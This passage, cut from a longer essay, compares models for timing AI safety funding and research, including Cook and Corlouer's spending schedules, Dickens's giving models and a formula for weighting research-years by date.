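where *l* sets how steep the curve is. Extra work achieves little when preparedness is low, a lot around the midpoint, and little again once success is likely. The funder chooses the schedule with the highest chance of success, averaged over the possible dates of AGI. A discount of 2 per cent a year allows for other catastrophes that would make the work useless.

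The table gives the best average spending rate for 2022 to 2030, as a share of the funder's capital per year. Cook and Corlouer thought the actual rate was at most 3 per cent when they wrote.

| Difficulty | Chance of success if AGI had come in 2022 | Median 2030 | Median 2040 | Median 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 10% | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 4% | 35% | 8% | 5–6.5% |

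The S-curve probably explains why the hard case has both the highest and the lowest rates. If AGI is likely around 2030, the funder must spend quickly to reach the steep part of the curve, but if it is likely around 2050, the funder can let the money grow first.

The curve also affects how much a larger budget is worth. In one set of Cook and Corlouer's results, going from a tenth of the actual budget to the full amount adds about 22 percentage points to the chance of success, and another tenfold increase adds 35. Under logarithmic returns, the two gains would be equal.

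The exact rates are unreliable because many of the model's roughly 40 inputs are guesses. When Cook allowed for uncertainty in nearly all of them, the best constant rate was only 4 to 6 per cent a year, and the best two-stage plan was about 8 per cent until 2030 and 6 per cent afterwards. In some cases, the choice of rate also makes little difference. Compared with spending a constant 4 per cent, the best schedule raises the chance of success, in relative terms, by 39 per cent in the medium case with a 2030 median, but by less than 2 per cent in the hard case with a 2050 median.

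The model can include a warning period, in which the funder learns that AGI is about to arrive and spends some of the remaining money. The chance of success is 36 per cent higher than with no warning if the funder can spend 10 per cent of that money over six months, and 56 per cent higher if the funder can spend 20 per cent over a year. Rather than favouring saving, the warning period raises the best spending rate before the warning. This may be because last-minute work acts like extra starting money and helps the funder reach the steep part of the curve.

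That result is less reliable than the others. One reviewer found that the value of last-minute spending changes depending on whether money is counted in dollars or millions of dollars. The rates in the table assume no warning, so this error doesn't affect them.

Cook and Corlouer think their model's biggest weakness is how it treats research that the funder doesn't pay for. The model doesn't represent this research separately, so a user can only approximate it by assuming that existing research grows by itself, or by raising the discount rate to allow for the chance that outsiders solve the problem. This weakness matters more now than in 2022, since AI companies do their own safety research and AI systems may soon do much more.

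### Dickens's slower schedule

Michael Dickens's 2021 model, in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Giving Now vs. Later?*, is simpler. A funder decides once a decade how much to spend on research, without knowing when AGI will arrive or how much research is needed to make it safe. If AGI arrives before enough research has been done, everyone dies. Otherwise, the funder can spend any remaining money on other good things.

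With a median AI timeline of 2050, the best spending rate peaks at about 3 per cent of capital a year. With a median a decade away, the best rate is 5 per cent for the first decade and 1 to 2 per cent after that. With a median a century away, it is zero for 50 years and then about 1 per cent a year.

One reason for the lower rates is that Dickens's funder values leftover money, whereas Cook and Corlouer's cares only about success. An earlier draft of Dickens's model, like theirs, gave leftover money no value. Its best rates were much higher, and in some conditions the funder spent everything at once.

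The models also differ on how quickly money can buy research. Dickens assumes that a funder can turn any amount into research instantly, so waiting does no harm unless AGI arrives first. In Cook and Corlouer's model, $100 million spent in one year produces 100^0.3, or about 4 units of research, while $10 million in each of ten years produces about 20. This is a strong reason to start early, and so is the fact that influence becomes more expensive every year.

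In *Donation Timing Under Uncertainty About AI Timelines*, Dickens (2026) reached a much higher rate for his own donations. He now assumes that his money will be useless after AI transforms the world, and wants to give equal amounts each year until then. If the transformation were equally likely to come in five or ten years, he would give 15 per cent of his starting wealth in each of the first five years and 5 per cent in each of the next five. With a median of seven years and a realistic spread of dates, he would start by giving around 20 per cent.

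A dispute in 2026 shows how much depends on investment returns. In Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, Will MacAskill and Tom Davidson discuss the case for large donors investing now and giving most of their money later, while AI is rapidly improving itself. They think investments could plausibly grow 10- to 100-fold, and that donors could then pay AI workers instead of struggling to hire people. MacAskill suggested in a draft that a large donor might give 5 per cent of their budget before the end of 2029.

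Carol N (2026), in *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*, argues for 30 to 50 per cent. Other future donors already hold shares in AI companies, so their money will grow too. A donor who gives $1 billion this year might supply half of all funding. If everyone's investments grow tenfold, the same donor could later give $10 billion but supply only 1 per cent. This applies the diminishing-returns argument to money, and it seems right if the new donors give to the same causes. MacAskill separately worries, against his own case, that learning to give well may take years of practice that AI labour cannot shorten.

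### Dollars are not research-years

A funder can't work out how much weight to give each year from any of these spending rates. On the best schedule, the last dollar spent today does as much good as it would if invested and spent later, because otherwise moving it would improve the schedule. At a return of 8.5 per cent, a dollar becomes $1.92 in eight years, so the last dollar spent in 2034 must do about 52 per cent as much good as the last one spent today. This is true whether the funder is spending 5 or 35 per cent of the capital each year.

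Unlike money, labour can't be stored, so a research-year left unused in 2027 does not become 1.085 research-years in 2028. As Dickens told a reader, people can save labour only by turning it into money and later using that money to hire, which may fail if nobody suitable is available.

He agreed that recruiting people is more like investing. He tried adding labour to his model, assuming that only 1 per cent of the necessary labour was available and that recruitment had a 20 per cent return. The best plan was then to only recruit until 2050, the median date for AGI, so half the time AGI would arrive before anyone had done any research. He wasn't sure he had modelled the problem correctly, and the plan makes sense only if early research has almost no chance of being enough.

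### The combined formula

A date weight takes everyone else's work as given and concerns the value of one more research-year. For a research-year done *t* years from now, it is

*w*(*t*) ∝ *g*(*t*) × Σ *p*(*T*) × *r*(*T* − *t*) ÷ *R*(*T*),

summed over every deadline *T* that comes after *t* + *L*. Here

- *g*(*t*) is the output of a research-year done then, compared with one done now
- *p*(*T*) is the chance that the deadline comes in year *T*
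- *r*(*T* − *t*) is the share of the research that is still relevant at the deadline
- *R*(*T*) is the total effort that people and AI systems will have put in by then
- *L* is the payoff lag.

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to". Dividing the result for each year by the result for year 0 gives today's research-year a weight of 1. The formula divides by total effort because it assumes logarithmic returns.

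The following numbers are illustrative. Suppose the deadline will come in 3, 8 or 20 years, with probabilities of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. Total effort will be 3, 12 or 60 by those dates, in any unit, and there is no payoff lag. With diminishing returns but no depreciation, the values are

year 0: 0.3 ÷ 3 + 0.4 ÷ 12 + 0.3 ÷ 60 = 0.138

year 5: 0.4 ÷ 12 + 0.3 ÷ 60 = 0.038

year 10: 0.3 ÷ 60 = 0.005.

The date weight for year 5 is 0.038 ÷ 0.138, or 0.28. Each row of the table adds one more force.

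| Forces included | Year 0 | Year 5 | Year 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lateness | 1 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Diminishing returns as well | 1 | 0.28 | 0.04 |
| Depreciation of 10% a year as well | 1 | 0.29 | 0.02 |
| Better tools as well | 1 | 0.86 | 0.20 |

Diminishing returns make by far the biggest difference before tools come in. The deadline in year 3 has a 30 per cent chance but accounts for 72 per cent of the value of a research-year done now.

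Depreciation barely changes the weights. It slightly raises the weight of research done in year 5, which is still fresh if the deadline comes in year 8. It lowers it for research done in year 10, which can only help if the deadline comes in year 20 and will have lost about two thirds of its value by then.

The last row assumes that tools triple a researcher's output by year 5 and raise it tenfold by year 10. For a later research-year to be worth as much as one done now, output would have to be about 3.5 times today's level in year 5 and about 50 times today's level in year 10.

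### How much better will tools make researchers?

A tripling in five years may sound like a lot, but tools have improved quickly at AI companies. Kwa (2026), writing for METR, started from Anthropic's report that its staff were adding eight times as much code a day as before coding agents. If coding used to take half of a researcher's time, and the other half is no faster, a standard economic model gives

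increase in output = 8^0.5 = 2.8.

Kwa's central estimate is lower, about 2.5, because AI tends to write longer code and people use it for things that hardly matter. If the new code is 1.83 times as long for the same purpose, the increase could be about 2. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion. In a March 2026 Anthropic poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent claimed about four times as much output with the company's latest model as with no AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

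These increases don't directly measure *g*, because they compare today's researchers with researchers who have no AI, whereas *g* compares later researchers with today's, who already have the tools. They also describe a company with enormous computing power. Kwa cites a suggestion from Greenblatt that progress in AI research rises with labour to the power of 0.55 if computing power stays the same. On that basis, tripling what each researcher can do raises progress only 1.8-fold, and the weight for year 5 is 0.53 instead of 0.86. Safety research may need less computing power, so its weight could fall by less.

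The last row of the table also holds total effort fixed while one researcher's output rises, which is correct only if the figures of 12 and 60 already include what the tools do for everyone else. If they don't, and the tools double total effort by year 8 and raise it fivefold by year 20, the weights fall to 0.46 for year 5 and 0.04 for year 10. Much of the apparent advantage of waiting for better tools disappears when every other researcher has them too.

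Total effort may grow quickly even without better tools. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. That sixfold rise in two years would be far faster than the growth in researchers, though some of the money pays for computing power and higher salaries. Coefficient Giving thinks money received today is worth more than money received in two years, because organisations need time to hire and plan.

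### If early success is out of reach

An S-curve can make early research look much less valuable than logarithmic returns do. To use one in the formula, a funder replaces 1 ÷ *R*(*T*) with the slope of the curve at *R*(*T*), which is proportional to

chance of success × (1 − chance of success).

Suppose the chance of success is 10 per cent if the deadline comes in year 3 and 50 per cent if it comes in year 8. The slopes of the success curve at those points are in the ratio 0.09 to 0.25, so extra work does almost three times as much good with the later deadline. If the deadline comes in year 20, success is almost certain on this curve and extra work adds almost nothing. Ignoring depreciation and tools, the weights for the three deadlines are 1, 0.79 and almost 0, compared with 1, 0.28 and 0.04 under logarithmic returns.

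A funder who thinks safety needs a large minimum amount of work should therefore worry much less about a five-year delay. But nobody has measured how much work it takes before the chance of success rises steeply. If that chance were 50 per cent at the first deadline, early work would be more valuable than the logarithmic formula implies.

### Obviation and early recruitment

Later AI research might make human research unnecessary. How this affects the date weights depends on whether it is more likely under some deadlines than others. If the chance is 50 per cent whatever the deadline, every research-year loses the same share of its value, so the weights stay the same. Such a chance can be a good reason to spend less on a topic, but not to do the work sooner.

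The chance that AI takes over the research favours early work if that chance is higher for later deadlines, which give AI more time. With chances of 0, 50 and 90 per cent for the three deadlines, 10 per cent depreciation and no better tools, the weight for year 5 falls from 0.29 to 0.15, and the weight for year 10 falls from 0.02 to 0.002.

Early work can also create later work. Suppose a research-year done now leads someone to do another in year 5 that nobody would otherwise have done. The value of the research-year done now then rises from 1 to 1 + *w*(5). Without better tools, that is 1.29, and the weight for year 5 becomes 0.29 ÷ 1.29, or 0.22. With better tools, the value is 1.86 and the weight for year 5 is 0.46.

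In this case, no improvement in tools could make year 5 the better choice, because the person recruited by the early research would have the better tools too. If *x* is the value of a research-year in year 5 before counting recruitment, its weight is *x* ÷ (1 + *x*), which is always less than one. The argument fails if research done in year 5 would attract even more people, or if the recruit would have joined the field anyway.

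### Counting the same thing twice

The formula has so many parts that it is easy to count one force twice. The clearest risk is the Center for AI Safety's 20 per cent discount rate, which is based on the growth of the field, because total effort already includes that growth. A funder who also applies this rate multiplies the correct weight for year 5, 0.29, by 0.8⁵ and gets 0.09.

Obviation raises a similar risk of double counting. If a funder includes the work of AI systems in *R*(*T*) and averages 1 ÷ *R*(*T*) over the possible amounts, that average already accounts for obviation, and the funder should not add a separate chance of it.

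Weights for leverage can overlap with crowding too. Multiplier starts with Greenblatt's split of when the important decisions will happen, then triples the weight on those before 2029 and cuts the weight on those after 2036 to a third. The shares for the four periods change from 15, 25, 20 and 40 per cent to 44, 24, 19 and 13 per cent. With a two-year lag, this lowers the date weight for 2034 from 0.47 to 0.23. In the grant example, the three later research-years are then worth about 0.7 of a research-year today instead of 1.4, which makes the experienced researcher the better choice.

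That extra weight is there partly because fewer people are working on AI now than will be later, so dividing by total effort as well would count crowding twice. It is also there because near-term work is easier to aim at the right companies and officials. *R*(*T*) doesn't include this second reason, so that part of the weight could reasonably stay. The multipliers come from a survey question about something slightly different, and according to the post, they could be completely wrong.

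Better knowledge is harder to classify. A researcher in 2034 will have a clearer idea of which problems matter, and a funder could count this as higher output or as less loss of relevance, but doing both would count it twice. The cleanest division is to put whatever makes a research-year more productive on a given problem into *g*, and whatever affects whether it is the right problem into *r*.

### From three deadlines to calendar years

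The three deadlines are too crude for a real decision, though they keep the arithmetic simple. If year 0 is 2026, 2034 is year 8, and research done that year just misses the middle deadline. With 10 per cent depreciation and no better tools, the students' three research-years are together worth 0.05 of one done today. If the middle deadline moves to year 9, they are worth 1.1 of one done today, which reverses the decision.

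A smooth distribution of deadlines avoids these jumps. Suppose the hazard rate *h* is constant, total effort grows by a fraction *b* each year, and output per research-year rises by a fraction *a*. Depreciation again cancels out, and the earlier formula for constant growth becomes

date weight = ((1 + *a*) × (1 − *h*) ÷ (1 + *b*))ᵗ.

The table uses growth in total effort of 21 per cent a year, the rate from the 2025 headcount.

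| Yearly rise in output per research-year | 2030, 12-year median | 2034, 12-year median | 2030, 4-year median | 2034, 4-year median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.37 | 0.14 | 0.23 | 0.05 |
| 10% | 0.54 | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.12 |
| 25% | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.57 | 0.32 |

A rise of 25 per cent a year roughly matches the tripling in five years and the tenfold rise in ten. The students in the grant example need a weight above one third to be the better choice. With a 12-year median, they are clearly the better choice if output rises 25 per cent a year, but slightly worse if it rises 10 per cent. With a 4-year median, they fall just short even at 25 per cent.

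Those weights again assume that better tools don't make total effort grow faster. If the tools help everyone equally, total effort eventually grows by a factor of (1 + *a*) × (1 + *b*) a year. The gain from the tools then cancels out, which leaves the weights in the first row. The choice of row therefore depends partly on how much later researchers will gain from tools that nobody else working on the problem has, and that gain is probably small.

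### Separate curves for different kinds of work

One set of weights can't suit every project, because deadlines, lags and depreciation vary so much. The next table compares three kinds of work, assuming the same effort totals as before and no improvement in tools. These numbers are also illustrative.

| Kind of work | Assumptions | Year 0 | Year 5 | Year 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent empirical work | Deadline chances of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1; no lag; 20% depreciation | 1 | 0.12 | 0.002 |
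| Foundational theory | Deadline chances of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3; four-year lag; 2% depreciation | 1 | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| Training | Same chances as theory; each trainee starts after three years and works until the deadline; no depreciation | 1 | 0.24 | 0.14 |

Urgent empirical work means tests and safeguards for systems that companies will release soon. Most of its value comes from the first deadline, so it is worth much less by year 5. Better tools might help this work more than they help theory, because researchers can often score the results. Even if the tools tripled its output by year 5, its weight would rise only to 0.36.

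Theory has almost the same weight in year 5 for a different reason. With a four-year lag, work done then is too late for the deadline in year 8 and can help only with the one in year 20. Theory done in year 10 can still meet that later deadline, and its results lose slightly less relevance before people need them, so its weight is a little higher. Theory started now is too late for the deadline in year 3. The lag would be shorter if AI systems could finish incomplete theory.

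These curves both start at 1, so they show when to do each kind of work but not whether a year of theory is worth more than a year of testing.

In the training row, the 1 stands for a year spent training one new researcher, and its value depends on how many years of research follow. The training adds nothing if the deadline comes in year 3, five research-years if it comes in year 8, and 17 if it comes in year 20. Allowing for crowding, a year of training is worth about 1.8 times as much as a research-year done now, provided the trainee would not otherwise have joined the field and never leaves. If half of the trainees leave immediately, it is worth 0.9 times as much.

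Training is also the most sensitive to automation. If human research stops mattering after year 8, training done now loses about a quarter of its value, but training done in year 5 produces nothing, because those trainees would start in year 8.

In Cook and Corlouer's second model, which deals with a similar choice, a community can either let its stock of skills, trust and knowledge grow or use it up on direct work that soon loses its value. If the median date for AGI is 2040 or 2050, the best plan uses at most about 3 per cent of the stock a year at first. If the median is 2030, it uses 5 to 10 per cent. In every case, the community works hardest after the most likely date for AGI, which one reader took as a sign of a flaw in the model.

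They attribute this to the community growing faster than the chance of AGI falls. Their distribution gives AGI very little chance of arriving in the first few years, and they say a higher chance would justify more direct work at the start. Several forecasters now think AI could pass a similar threshold within a year or two, so anyone using the model today should immediately put much more effort into direct work than those percentages imply.
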